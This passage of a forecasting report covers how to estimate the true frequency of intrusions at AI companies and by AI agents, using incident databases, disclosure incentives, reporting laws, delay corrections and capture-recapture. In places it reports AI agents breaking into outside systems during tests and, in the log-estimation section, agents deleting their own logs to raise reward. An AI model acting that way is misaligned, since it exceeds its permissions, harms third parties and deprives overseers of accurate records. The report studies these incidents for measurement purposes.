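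Nobody has shown that the model classifies intrusions reliably. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compared eight language models with two human experts on ten incidents. The best models agreed with the experts' joint verdict about as well as the experts had agreed with each other, but only one of the ten incidents came from the privacy and security domain.

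According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, only 2% of incidents in the tracker are labelled as happening before the AI system's release. Several of the best-documented intrusions by agents happened during tests, so the tracker contains few events of that type, whatever their domain.

### A forecast of AIID totals

A small team that met at a forecasting hackathon forecast the AIID's yearly totals from its 2010 to 2025 data, with the MIT labels. Their main model is a Poisson regression in which the expected number of incidents grows by a constant percentage each year, except that the growth rate can change in 2021, when the count began to climb faster. The team also gave recent years more weight.

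The latest year was incomplete, so the team divided its count by the share of a year's incidents usually recorded by the same month. For example, if editors had recorded 180 incidents by September, and 60% of a year's incidents had usually been recorded by then, the full-year estimate would be 180 ÷ 0.6 = 300. This does not fully correct for incidents that editors add years later, and the team lists a proper correction as future work.

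To test the model, the team forecast 2022, 2023 and 2024 using only incidents from earlier years. It compared these forecasts with a simple baseline, the average of the previous three years multiplied by recent growth.

| Year | Recorded incidents | Model's forecast | Model's error | Baseline's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 98 | 91 | 7 | 3 |
| 2023 | 149 | 120 | 29 | 21 |
| 2024 | 215 | 204 | 11 | 55 |
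| Average | | | 15.7 | 26.4 |

The model had a smaller average error than the baseline, 10.6% against 14.3%, but only because of 2024. The baseline was closer in the other two years. The team switched off the adjustment for incomplete years during these tests, so the tests do not measure how well that adjustment works.

The uncertainty ranges have had even less testing. The team adjusted the ranges' width until the 90% ranges contained all three results, then called them well calibrated. But ranges that contain the result only 60% of the time would still contain three out of three independent results about 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6).

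The model's central forecast for 2025 was 302 incidents, about 17% below Stanford HAI's figure of 362, although the two counts may differ slightly in method. For 2030 the team forecasts between 1,250 and 2,500 incidents, which it describes as a 6- to 11-fold increase, measured from the 215 recorded for 2024. Measured from the model's own forecast for 2025, the increase is 4- to 8-fold.

We would learn little about intrusions from even a perfect forecast of these totals. Suppose five of the 362 incidents in 2025 were intrusions, and intrusions tripled to 15 the next year while the number of other incidents stayed the same. The total would rise by 10, or less than 3%, which is well within the model's usual error. A wave of deepfake scams, or another research project like the one on Kosovo, would change the total much more. The team notes that one person compiled half of the reports, so the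 totals its model forecasts depend partly on how much work that person does.

The team's breakdown by category doesn't solve this problem. Incidents in the privacy and security category fell from 14 in 2023 to 12 in 2024, yet the model projects 123 by 2030. The team designed the model so that no category's forecast could decline, though a forecaster would want to consider that possibility.

### What forecasters can use

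The databases are most useful for finding cases. The AIID links each entry to the original reports, including those on the break-ins by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and by a Claude model during one of Anthropic's tests. Its classifications can also help define a reference class. McGregor separates security incidents, in which an AI system is the target, from deliberate misuse and from accidents, and advises people to specify which they mean. An intrusion by an AI agent in a badly isolated test is closest to an accident, so a search limited to security incidents could miss it.

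Once a forecaster has checked the entries and removed duplicates, the count gives a lower bound on the number of intrusions. For recent months, this can be far below the true number. The AIID's batch for May to July had one clear intrusion by AI agents. The Australian portal case and the intrusions during Anthropic's tests also happened before August, but they came to light too late to be included.

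None of the databases records exposure, so none is enough on its own to calculate a rate. Atherton and McGregor warn against using incident counts to compare safety without a defensible measure of exposure. Dividing the number of intrusions recorded in the AIID by lab-years would still not give a reliable rate, because the share of intrusions that get reported is unknown.

Inclusion rules also change. The OECD replaced its classification software in November 2024 and has been relabelling earlier entries, and the AIID issued an expanded guide in October 2026. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, and CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* says that conflicting definitions make databases hard to compare. Forecasters who want a trend should therefore download one copy of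 one database and apply their own definition of an intrusion to every year in it. Reclassifying the entries this way is feasible for the AIID, which has fewer than 2,000 incidents, but it cannot recover attacks that the database's editors left out.

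## Why incidents go undetected or undisclosed

Mengesha and colleagues divide the path to a public database into six stages: detection, attribution to AI, recording, disclosure, capture by the database, and fit with its scope. A count includes only events that pass all six, so an intrusion can be lost long before a database editor would see it.

If 70% of the intrusions that reach each of the six stages pass it, only about 12% get into the database (0.7⁶). The same kinds of event also tend to be more likely to pass at each stage, so the mix of recorded intrusions is distorted as well as the total. If a ransomware attack is twice as likely as a quiet theft to pass each of three stages, and equally likely to pass the others, it is eight times as likely to appear in the database.

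### The six stages

Detection depends heavily on what the intruder wants. Because extortionists announce themselves and spies do not, the record understates espionage more than extortion. Automated monitoring also misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Most of those were presumably ordinary faults, and an intruder who is hiding should be harder to detect. Companies also differ in how well they look, so the company with the best monitoring may record the most incidents.

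A victim that notices an intrusion by an AI agent may not realise that the intruder was an AI. Hugging Face realised this in July, although it could not tell whose agents they were. A less watchful victim might blame a human hacker, which would lower the count of intrusions by agents and raise the count for people. Attacks on AI infrastructure are also hard to identify because they look like any other cyberattack. According to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), attackers overwhelmingly prefer phishing, stolen credentials and compromised suppliers to methods aimed at the AI model itself. A break-in with a stolen password may therefore end up in general crime statistics, with no sign that the victim trains AI models. Misattribution can also inflate a count, as when LiteLLM got the blame for exposures that began with Trivy.

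Short log retention removes old and slow intrusions from the total because the evidence is deleted before anyone finds them. The EU AI Act requires logs of high-risk AI systems to be kept for at least six months, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this period may end before anyone recognises a slow compromise. Anthropic found its January 2026 intrusion in August. If it had kept test transcripts for only six months, it would already have deleted the evidence.

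Missing details also make reported incidents harder to classify. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that public incident data usually leave out sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning. Without that reasoning, a forecaster may be unable to tell an agent that broke in knowingly from one that mistook a real company for a practice target.

Serious incidents are more likely to be disclosed than minor ones. In Verizon's data on finance and insurance, 28% of the incidents in the 2025 edition were confirmed breaches. Among organisations with at least 1,000 employees, the share was about 87%, and in the next edition it was 96%. Mengesha and colleagues think that large banks deal with minor incidents internally and, mainly when data may have leaked, call in the outside investigators who supply Verizon's figures. Poor security at large banks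 is unlikely to explain such high shares. A forecaster who took these figures at face value would underestimate how often large firms have incidents and overestimate how often an incident becomes a breach.

Even a disclosed incident may not reach a database. In *Position*, Bieringer, Mc Gregor and colleagues compared nine collections of AI incidents and flaws. Five relied mostly on research papers and news stories, three took direct submissions, and only one used anonymous reports. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public, but 123 named contributors had sent 84% of the 5,866 it had received by May 2026. According to Mengesha and colleagues, most contributors submit articles they happen to come across. Dramatic events reported in English are therefore more likely to be recorded than, for example, a compromise that a small supplier describes only on its technical blog.

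Finally, the AI Incident Database applies its scope rules in a way that excludes most attacks on AI infrastructure, because no AI system caused the harm. This is the easiest gap to fill, since forecasters can look for the excluded cases in other sources, which they cannot do for intrusions that were never detected.

### Why companies stay silent

Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, blames product liability for much of the failure to disclose incidents. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026), he argues that a lawsuit for damages has to establish a harm, and an incident report is a written description of one. Plaintiffs can demand such documents in court, so the companies that best understand a failure have the strongest reason not to write it down.

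The risk of being sued has grown. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, with about 2,000 similar lawsuits waiting on the result. McGregor says that instead of incident records, many companies keep what he calls "incident analogues", such as bug reports and user complaints, which serve some of the same purposes without mentioning harm. A company could truthfully say that it has recorded few AI incidents even if it has detailed files on many.

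McGregor advises companies to have their own lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing the companies' liability. That could make AI systems safer, but it would not give outsiders any more incidents to count.

The liability argument applies most directly to intrusions by AI agents, because the owner of a computer that an agent enters has an obvious party to sue. An AI developer whose systems are breached is itself a victim, although people whose data leaked may still sue, as they did after the Mercor breach.

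Protecting trade secrets is another reason not to disclose incidents. The owner of ordinary software can often share just the faulty part of a program, but Bieringer and colleagues point out that demonstrating a flaw in an AI model may mean revealing the model or its data. Some experts whom Pustozerova and colleagues consulted also worried that incident reports could leak, or that attackers could target the systems that store them.

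Legal protection might persuade more companies to share what they know. Geller (2026) reports in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* that associations of infrastructure operators asked Congress in November 2026 to renew such a law for ten years. The law shields companies from some lawsuits over the threat information they share. The associations' lobbying suggests that liability matters to operators, though companies would welcome protection from lawsuits in any case.

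### Why companies disclose

Concealing a breach can be expensive. In 2018 Altaba, formerly Yahoo, agreed to pay $35 million after the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged it with failing to disclose a large breach. Suppliers also face pressure from customers. Meta paused its work with Mercor within days of Mercor's breach, and a supplier that hid such an incident would risk losing the customer permanently.

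A company may also disclose an intrusion because it expects that someone else will if it doesn't. Once a victim, a journalist or a criminal gang knows about the intrusion, the company gains little by staying silent, and an early, detailed account may earn it some credit for openness. But a company that publishes more than its rivals can look as though it has the worst agents, as Anthropic might in METR's collection.

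McGregor wants governments to begin with security incidents because the incentives are easier to manage. Governments have shared information about software vulnerabilities for decades, and companies generally accept that this benefits them. Collecting evidence of harmful products meets far more resistance because the evidence helps people sue. The proposal would do most to improve base rates for attacks on AI infrastructure. It would help less with intrusions by AI agents, where the AI is the intruder and the victim may have nothing to do with AI, so a register of attacks on AI systems could leave out the Australian Medicare portal case.

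### Measured silence

In 2018, Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne tried to measure concealment by comparing cyberattacks that US companies had disclosed voluntarily with attacks that companies had concealed and outsiders had later uncovered. Share prices fell by about 3.6% in the month when a concealed attack was discovered, but by only 0.7% for disclosed attacks. They concluded that managers conceal the more severe attacks, and tend to disclose an attack when investors already put its likelihood at about 40%.

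Part of the larger fall could be a penalty for the concealment itself. The sample also leaves out every attack that nobody uncovered, and it predates the SEC's current incident rule. But if the finding still holds, the record underrepresents both minor and severe incidents. Companies handle minor incidents internally because nobody else needs to know, and keep quiet about some of the worst because disclosure would be costly.

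A November 2026 study, *Whose Risks Count?*, examined what companies tell investors about AI, using 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies registered with the SEC. Language models sorted the incidents and the risks described in the filings into the same 24 types, and agreed closely with a human on samples of 100. For 1,901 incidents, the company involved had filed reports both before and after.

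In half of those cases (950), neither filing disclosed that type of risk, and the researchers call these incidents "missed". The missed share was lower, between 30% and 42%, for security vulnerabilities and for cyberattacks and weapons. Companies themselves reported only 33 of all 1,901 incidents (1.7%). An earlier study of SEC filings found a similar rate, 1.3%.

Neither 50% nor 1.7% can be used as a reporting rate for intrusions, because all 1,901 incidents were already public and the study cannot show how many stay secret. "Missed" means that the filings never mentioned the type of risk, which is different from hiding the event. Many of the incidents were also too small to matter to an investor in a company the size of Alphabet. The 1.7% does show that the absence of incidents from a company's filings is very weak evidence that it had none.

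The 50% figure also depends on how broad the risk categories are. It falls to 42% with seven broad groups instead of 24 types, and to 26% if any mention of harm from AI counts as disclosure. The study also excludes private companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which is its most serious gap for this report. OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet.

### Duties to report

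Several laws now override a company's choice, at least on paper. The table covers the main European and American ones.

| Law | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | What the public sees | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | No fixed number of days; 2 to 15 under a voluntary code | No required publication | In force |
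| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death, or serious harm to health, property, rights, the environment or critical infrastructure | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | No required publication | Applies from August 2026, but most duties on high-risk systems start later |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 | In force |
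| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of the most advanced models | Same definition as California's | 72 hours | No individual reports | Starts in January 2027 |
| SEC incident rule | Companies registered with the SEC | Cyber incident that the company judges material | Four business days after that judgement | The filing itself | Adopted in July 2023 |
| CIRCIA (US) | Operators of critical infrastructure | Substantial cyber incident, or ransom payment | 72 hours, or 24 hours for a ransom | Anonymised summaries | Final rule under White House review |
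| NIS2 (EU) | Larger organisations in essential sectors, including cloud providers | Significant incident | Warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report in a month | Only what authorities or companies choose to publish | In force through national laws |

If a spy copied the weights of a private American developer's best model and nobody was hurt, the theft would fall outside the Californian and New York definitions, which cover stolen weights only if death or injury results. The SEC rule would not apply either, because the developer is private. The clearest duty comes from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they comply with Article 55. Signatories commit to sending the EU's AI Office a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, which explicitly includes the copying of weights. But the AI Office need not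 publish these reports, so the public count of stolen weights could stay at zero even if every developer complied fully.

Most of the known intrusions by AI agents probably fall outside the state laws as well, since they injured nobody. One clause in California's definition requires no harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, provided the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The clause would not cover an agent that breaks into a stranger's server without deceiving its developer.

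In the EU, Article 73 reports go mainly to national authorities and Article 55 reports go to the AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues note that nobody has to combine or publish them. Article 73 will produce few reports for now because the EU has postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and, for some products, August 2028 (Pustozerova and colleagues).

CIRCIA, which Congress passed in 2022, has been slow to take effect. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) reports that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had already missed a statutory deadline. CISA then missed the September target too. It has since sent the final rule to the White House budget office, according to the law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*. Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting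 Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026) reports that the rule was still awaiting review on 10 November. The rule's final text will determine which AI companies, if any, count as critical infrastructure.

Two bills in Congress deal specifically with AI. H.R. 9333 largely follows McGregor's approach, directing NIST, the US standards agency, to set up a voluntary reporting programme and a national database of AI vulnerabilities, failures and other flaws, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*. McGregor supports starting with voluntary reporting but expects a political fight over definitions and thresholds. H.R. 9477, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), would require developers to report incidents within seven days, according to the bill tracker PRIA. Neither bill had come close to becoming law by mid-September. Saxena (2026),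 in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the AI bills approved by committees over the summer had reached the House floor.

### How a flat rate can look like a rising one

A new disclosure law could raise the number of recorded incidents even if the number of actual incidents stayed the same. Suppose intruders break into AI companies 100 times every year. If 10% of the intrusions become public in the first year and the law raises that share to 25% in the second, recorded intrusions rise from 10 to 25, an increase of 150%.

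The true rate could even fall while the recorded count rises. If only 80 intrusions occurred in the second year, the record would contain 20, still double the first year's total. This could realistically happen because disclosure can make companies more careful. *Whose Risks Count?* cites research showing that injuries at American mines fell after operators had to publish their safety records in financial filings.

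Company filings show that disclosures of AI risk can grow quickly for reasons other than incidents. At the end of 2022, only one company in the study disclosed a risk from AI-enabled cyberattacks or weapons. By the third quarter of 2026, 45% did. Across all types of risk, there were 972 cases in which a company began disclosing a new type, and only 6% of these followed an incident of the same type at the same company in the previous year. The study suggests that companies were reacting together to the release of ChatGPT.

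A new disclosure requirement can also make disclosures more common but less informative. Companies that warned investors about cyber risks used to be more likely than others to suffer a breach later. That link weakened after SEC guidance in 2011 led companies to include such warnings regardless of their exposure.

A famous case can have the same effect as a new law, because people then look for similar ones. Anthropic searched its logs after OpenAI's disclosure in July and found intrusions that were months old. If incidents are counted by disclosure date, these look like a burst in the second half of 2026. Once companies have searched their old logs, the count could drop again even if no one is safer. A famous lawsuit might instead reduce reporting, if McGregor is right about liability.

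Changes in who reports incidents can also create a false decline in their number. Verizon's count of breaches at large financial organisations fell from 117 to 50 between its 2025 and 2026 reports, even though its count for the whole sector rose. Mengesha and colleagues attribute the fall to noise and to changes in which organisations supplied data.

Some patterns help distinguish more reporting from more attacks. A new reporting requirement should raise the count abruptly when it takes effect, mostly by adding minor incidents that companies used to keep private. If attacks are becoming more common, the count should also rise for events that companies can't easily hide, such as thefts in which a gang publishes the stolen data. New York starts collecting reports in January 2027, so its first annual total will have no earlier one to compare with.

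## Correcting counts for missing and late reports

The number of incidents on record depends on how many occurred and on what share of them became public:

*recorded incidents = true incidents × reporting rate*

Dividing the recorded number by the reporting rate gives the true number. *Surveying Residential Burglaries* (2012), a study of ten cities in North Carolina, gives the example of a police department that recorded 1,000 burglaries in 2009. A national survey found that victims reported 57.3% of burglaries that year, so the true number was about 1,745 (1,000 ÷ 0.573).

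The 57.3% had to come from the survey because police files don't include burglaries that nobody reported. Similarly, if ten intrusions at AI companies are recorded, the true total could be 10, 100 or 1,000, so any correction needs outside information or an assumption.

Estimating a trend from reported counts also requires an assumption about how reporting rates changed. The burglary study discusses an article that said crime had dropped by 7.1% in a year, and points out that this is true only if victims were exactly as likely to call the police in both years.

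### Late reports

Some incidents are missing from the record only because they haven't become public yet. Insurers call these "incurred but not reported", and statisticians call estimating them nowcasting. Suppose 40% of the intrusions that ever become public do so within a year. If we know of 20 intrusions that happened a year ago, we should expect about 20 ÷ 0.4 = 50 to become public eventually. Under the Poisson model, the 95% interval for a count of 20 is 12 to 31, so the interval for the eventual total is about 31 to 77, even if the 40% is exactly right.

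The 40% has to be estimated from older incidents. Recent incidents in any database all have short delays, so a simple average of past delays would be too short. An intrusion from June 2026 can be in the record in December only if it became public within six months. The break-in at OpenAI's staff forum took more than a year to become public, so a similar case from June would still be missing.

Sangari and Dallal (2022), in *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents*, correct for late reports by starting with the longest delays and working down. For each length of delay, they divide the number of incidents with that delay by the estimated number of incidents old enough to show it. They use the results to calculate the share of incidents that are public at each age, then divide each month's count by the share for its age.

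They applied the method to a private collection of US incidents merged from several sources. The distribution of delays had two peaks, which they interpreted as two groups of incidents. Companies discovered 8% to 18% of incidents almost immediately, and the rest took much longer to discover and disclose. The average delay in the fast group rose from under 60 days before 2016 to around 140 days in early 2018. Raw incident counts fell after 2016, but the corrected counts rose.

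To test the method, Sangari and Dallal took the incidents known at the end of 2017, predicted how many would be known a year later, and compared the predictions with the record. The predictions were too low for the more recent months, but when the test was repeated a year later, they were too high for most months. The rising trend is plausible because insurers also reported one, but the size of the correction for recent months is unreliable.

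Xu, Sun and Zhao (2024), in *Bayesian Nowcasting Data Breach IBNR Incidents*, report better results. They used records of breaches from 2018 to 2023 collected by the Identity Theft Resource Center, an American nonprofit. Their model lets the number of reports vary with the month of the breach and the reporting delay. They fitted it to what was known at the end of 2022 and checked it against the 2023 reports.

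| Month of breach | Known at end of 2022 | Model's estimate | Known within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | 75 | 77 | 77 |
| September 2022 | 136 | 184 | 162 |
| December 2022 | 155 | 265 | 272 |
| All of 2022 | 1,309 | 1,722 | 1,681 |

The paper gives the February figures directly. The others are its cost estimates divided by the $4.35 million it assumes each breach costs. The model's typical error was less than half that of the best of four standard methods. One of the four methods was the chain ladder, which assumes that reports on every month's breaches arrive in the same proportions over time. The paper gives its whole sample as 859 breaches, about half the number its figures imply for 2022 alone, and does not explain the discrepancy.

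A bigger limitation is that Xu and colleagues left out every breach that took more than a year to become public, which would exclude the OpenAI forum case. They also left out every breach with no figure for the number of people affected, which would exclude most thefts of model weights. The model is therefore good at predicting ordinary breaches that become public within a year, which are the easiest to predict.

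Newer methods, such as the one in *Machine learning in an expectation-maximisation framework for nowcasting* (2025), also use details of each event to predict its reporting delay. They need far more past cases than the public record of attacks on AI companies contains.

A simpler improvement would be to measure delays properly. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (2026) used weekly copies of a database of armed conflicts, saved over almost a year, to record when each event first appeared. Anyone could do the same with the AI incident databases.

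### When delays change, or reports never come

Delay corrections assume that future reports will arrive about as quickly as past ones. *A Unified Micro-Model for Loss Reserves, IBNR and Unearned Premium Risk* (2025) gives an insurance example in which doubling the reporting delay raised the unreported share of claims by about 17%, and halving it cut the share by over 25%. A new disclosure law could change delays at AI companies by at least that much. Suppose 50 intrusions from last year will eventually become public, and a law has raised the share disclosed within a year from 40% to 80%. We would know of 40 intrusions, and dividing by the old 40% would give an estimate of 100, twice the true number.

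Searches of old logs can cause the same error. Anthropic had begun to look harder, which led it to disclose its January 2026 intrusion, more than seven months late. Adding that delay to the data makes reporting look slow when it may be speeding up.

Reporting delays also differ greatly between kinds of AI incident. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* found a median delay of one day for deepfake incidents after 2021 in the AI Incident Database, and a mean delay of 170 days for self-driving car incidents. The fitted curve for the self-driving car incidents implies a median of about 17 days, so a few very late reports account for most of the mean.

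The same study compared the database with the collision reports that California requires from companies testing self-driving cars. The database had at most four incidents a month, and the official record had up to 22. The two series had a correlation of only 0.12, and shifting one by up to six months in either direction never raised it above 0.20. Late reports therefore explain little of the gap, and most of the collisions probably never reached the database. After the operator Cruise suspended its service in October 2023, its collisions in the official record fell almost to zero, while the database's count rose because of the press coverage.

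Correcting for reporting delays can't recover incidents that never become public. If intruders broke into AI companies 500 times and only 50 cases will ever become public, a perfect correction would raise a count of 20 known cases only to 50. The correction divides the known count by a reporting rate, so it also leaves a count of zero unchanged. There is no confirmed theft of closed weights from a leading developer, for example, so the corrected count is also zero.

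Incidents that will be reported very late are hard to distinguish from those that will never be reported. Sangari and Dallal point out that none of the earlier methods could handle delays longer than any yet observed. They cite a breach at the hotel company Marriott that occurred in 2014 and became public in 2018. Some AI developers have not existed that long.

### Estimating missing incidents from two lists

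Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The method, called capture-recapture, also works with two incomplete lists of incidents. Suppose one list has 40 intrusions, another has 30, and 12 are on both. The second list caught 12 of the first list's 40, or 30%. If it catches 30% of all intrusions, its 30 cases imply a total of 100:

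*40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100*

The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 intrusions, so about 42 are missing from both. The simple formula tends to be too high when the overlap is small, and it gives no answer when there is no overlap. Chapman's version corrects for this by adding one to each count and subtracting one at the end:

*(41 × 31 ÷ 13) − 1 ≈ 97*

The usual 95% interval around that estimate runs from about 65 to 129. Even this wide interval assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an intrusion on one list is no more or less likely than any other intrusion to be on the second.

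Databases that draw on the same news are not independent. Suppose there were 100 intrusions and journalists covered only 50. One database lists 40 of those 50 and another lists 30. Even if each selects at random, we should expect 24 to be on both lists. The simple estimate is then 40 × 30 ÷ 24 = 50, which is the number that reached the news, not the 100 that occurred. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor both rely heavily on news reports, so an estimate from comparing them would be too low for the same reason.

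Other problems push the estimate up. In each row below, the true number is 100 and the lists contain 40 and 30 intrusions.

| On both lists | Seen in total | Simple estimate | What could cause this overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 46 | 50 | Both lists draw on the same news |
| 12 | 58 | 100 | The lists are independent |
| 8 | 62 | 150 | Four matches missed because the lists give different dates |
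| 4 | 66 | 300 | Editors avoid cases that the other list already has |

An application to cybercrime shows how much the assumptions matter. *Estimating The Number Of Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Junger and colleagues, 2025) combined three lists of attacks on Dutch companies from 2019 to 2022, taken from the police, a firm that helps victims recover, and the websites where gangs publish stolen data. For large companies, the police list had 48 attacks and the recovery firm's had 11, with 10 in common. The simple formula estimates a total of 53 attacks, fewer than the 57 that appear across the three lists. Victims who hired the firm were evidently more likely than others to go to the police.

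With a third list, researchers can adjust for such links between pairs of lists. Meurs and colleagues did this and estimated that there were 138 attacks on large companies and 219 on medium-sized ones, of which about 40% were on at least one list. For small companies, the estimated number of attacks missing from all three lists ranged from 1,273 to 7,057, which is too wide to be useful.

Even the better estimates depend on the choice of model. When Meurs and colleagues allowed for one more link, between the police and the gangs' websites, their estimate of unseen attacks on large companies rose from 81 to 169. Two standard criteria for choosing between the models gave opposite results. The team kept the model without that link, partly because leaving out the small companies gave almost the same estimate. They estimated the annual risk for large companies at 1.3%, compared with 3.2% in a government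 survey. They consider the two sources consistent, and suggest that the survey may include failed attacks and indirect victims.

Nobody has comparable lists of intrusions at AI companies. Anthropic's first search of its transcripts found three incidents, and its wider search found four, including those three. The formula gives a total of 3 × 4 ÷ 3 = 4, which would mean no incidents remain unfound. But the two searches were not independent, because Anthropic had come across the fourth incident while preparing transcripts for METR, before the wider search began.

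### Actions missing from an agent's logs

A company that reads all of its logs will still undercount what its agents did if the logs are incomplete. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, ran five studies, with criteria fixed in advance, to test whether capture-recapture can estimate how many actions the logs missed. In the first four, AI agents worked through queues of tickets, and Theodoro simulated the loss of records from complete logs. The fifth replayed recorded sessions on a live system and repeatedly shut down the components that carry the logs.

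The live system kept three records: the agent software's own log, the receiving server's log, and the final state of the files and data the agent had changed. About 7% of actions appeared in none of them. Theodoro combined the two logs into one list, treated the final state as the other, and used the simple formula above with a specially widened interval.

The 95% interval contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs (97%). The typical error was about 4 actions in runs of 316 to 353 actions, while counting only the recorded actions typically missed 22. This result met the test's criterion, but Theodoro had excluded another 23 runs because of technical faults, many of them made while the laptop's battery was low. If those runs count as failures, the success rate falls to 269 of 300 (90%), which is too low to show that the method met its target.

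Without the final state, the interval contained the true count in only 10 of 277 runs, and the estimates were 54 actions too low on average. The outages removed the same records from both logs, just as two databases both miss incidents that journalists don't cover.

Theodoro concludes that the method needs six conditions.

| Condition | How often the 95% interval was right when it failed |
|---|---|
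| No trusted counter numbers every action (if one does, use it instead) | Not applicable |
| Records of the same action can be matched exactly | 89% and 40%, in two settings |
| At least two logs list every action separately, and neither loses a whole batch at once | 76% when no log listed batched actions; 34% to 61% when whole batches went missing |
| One record is of a different kind from the others | 4% |
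| Actions that the logs lose are as visible in that record as the rest | 19% |
| The interval allows for losing many records in a row | 56% |

A failed condition doesn't show up in the estimate, so someone has to check the design of the system. The fifth condition is the most worrying for intrusions. Theodoro cites research in which agents deleted parts of their own logs, sometimes without being asked, when doing so raised their reward. An agent that hid only its unauthorised actions would break the condition, and the live study didn't include one. The method is more promising for accidental gaps in logs than for deliberate ones.

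### Flat multipliers

When there is no second list, some guides suggest multiplying the count by a fixed number. *Incident Database Integration*, an online guide to estimating risks from AI systems, advises readers to "multiply by 5-20×" to allow for under-reporting. Elsewhere it assumes that about 10% of incidents get reported, and it lists reporting rates from 1–5% for companies' internal tools to 30–50% for finance. It gives no source for any of these figures. The listed rates imply multipliers from 2 to 100, so they don't support a range of 5 to 20.

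The best-sourced multiplier for cyber incidents is larger. *Modeling Under-Reporting in Cyber Incidents* (Sangari, Dallal and Whitman, 2022) compared public databases with insurance claims, which it treated as a complete record. It estimated that the databases contain about 3% of all cyber incidents, which implies a multiplier of 33. But the multiplier differed by a factor of about 100 between kinds of company and incident, and it was close to 1 for companies with high revenue. The 3% mostly reflects very small firms, which are by far the most numerous.

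Insurance claims are a complete record only of incidents that a company notices and that cost it money it can claim back, so they are not evidence that large AI developers disclose nearly everything. The intrusion into OpenAI's staff forum may have led to no claim, and an undetected theft of weights would not lead to one.

| Event | Record | Share recorded | Implied multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
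| US burglaries, 2024 | Police | 41% | 2.4 |
| Ransomware at large Dutch companies | Gangs' websites | 14% | 7 |
| Ransomware at medium-sized Dutch companies | Gangs' websites | 10% | 10 |
| Deadbolt ransomware, mostly against individuals and small firms | Police | 2.8% to 5.1% | 20 to 36 |
| US cyber incidents, companies of all sizes | Public databases | 3% | 33 |

The figures for gangs' websites come from dividing the attacks listed there by the totals that Meurs and colleagues estimated. The Deadbolt figures come from separate research that Meurs and colleagues cite.

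None of these rates was measured at AI companies, so a forecaster should state a range and the reasons for it. For intrusions that an AI developer has noticed and that an outsider, such as a customer or a criminal gang, also knows about, a reporting rate of 10% to 50% seems reasonable. This range includes the burglary and Dutch ransomware figures but excludes those dominated by individuals and tiny firms. Four known intrusions would then imply between 8 and 40 in total. The range is a judgement, and evidence from even one developer's complete internal records should replace it.

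The table cannot be used to correct counts of quiet thefts by governments. For these, the forecaster can only assume a reporting rate and state it, for example by giving one estimate for a rate of 20% and another for 2%.

Corrections for late and missing reports can also overlap. If 20 incidents are public so far, these are 40% of the incidents that will ever become public, and a quarter of all incidents ever do, then the estimated total is 20 ÷ 0.4 ÷ 0.25 = 200. But if the quarter is the share of all incidents that are public today, it already accounts for late reports, and the estimate is 20 ÷ 0.25 = 80.

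## Turning a short record into a probability

Suppose five AI developers have each guarded their model weights for four years with no known theft. The record is then zero thefts in 20 lab-years. How likely is at least one theft among the five over the next year, another 5 lab-years? The real record also has no confirmed theft of closed weights from a leading developer.

Theft is still possible after four years without a recorded case, but dividing events by exposure gives a rate of 0 ÷ 20 = 0 and a forecast of 0%, which is too low. A better method treats the true rate as unknown and averages over the rates that could have produced the record.

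### A forecast from a count of zero

Under the Poisson model, if thefts occur at a rate of λ per lab-year, the probability of seeing none in 20 lab-years is e^(−20λ). That probability is 82% if λ is 0.01, 37% if λ is 0.05, and 2% if λ is 0.2. This clean record is therefore strong evidence against high rates but almost no evidence against low ones.

The forecaster also needs a prior, which specifies how plausible each rate seemed before anyone looked at the record. Statisticians often use a gamma distribution, because it keeps the algebra simple. It gives each rate a weight proportional to

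*λ^(α−1) × e^(−βλ)*

where the forecaster chooses α and β. The probability of seeing n thefts in T lab-years is proportional to λ^n × e^(−Tλ). Multiplying the two expressions gives

*λ^(α+n−1) × e^(−(β+T)λ)*

This is another gamma distribution, with α + n in place of α and β + T in place of β. So the prior works like an imaginary record of α thefts in β lab-years, which the forecaster adds to the real one.

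For any given rate, the chance of no theft in the next m lab-years is e^(−mλ). Averaging this over the updated distribution gives the gamma-Poisson forecast:

*chance of at least one theft = 1 − ((β + T) ÷ (β + T + m))^(α+n)*

In the example, n is 0, T is 20 and m is 5. A common default, the Jeffreys prior, sets α to 0.5 and β to 0:

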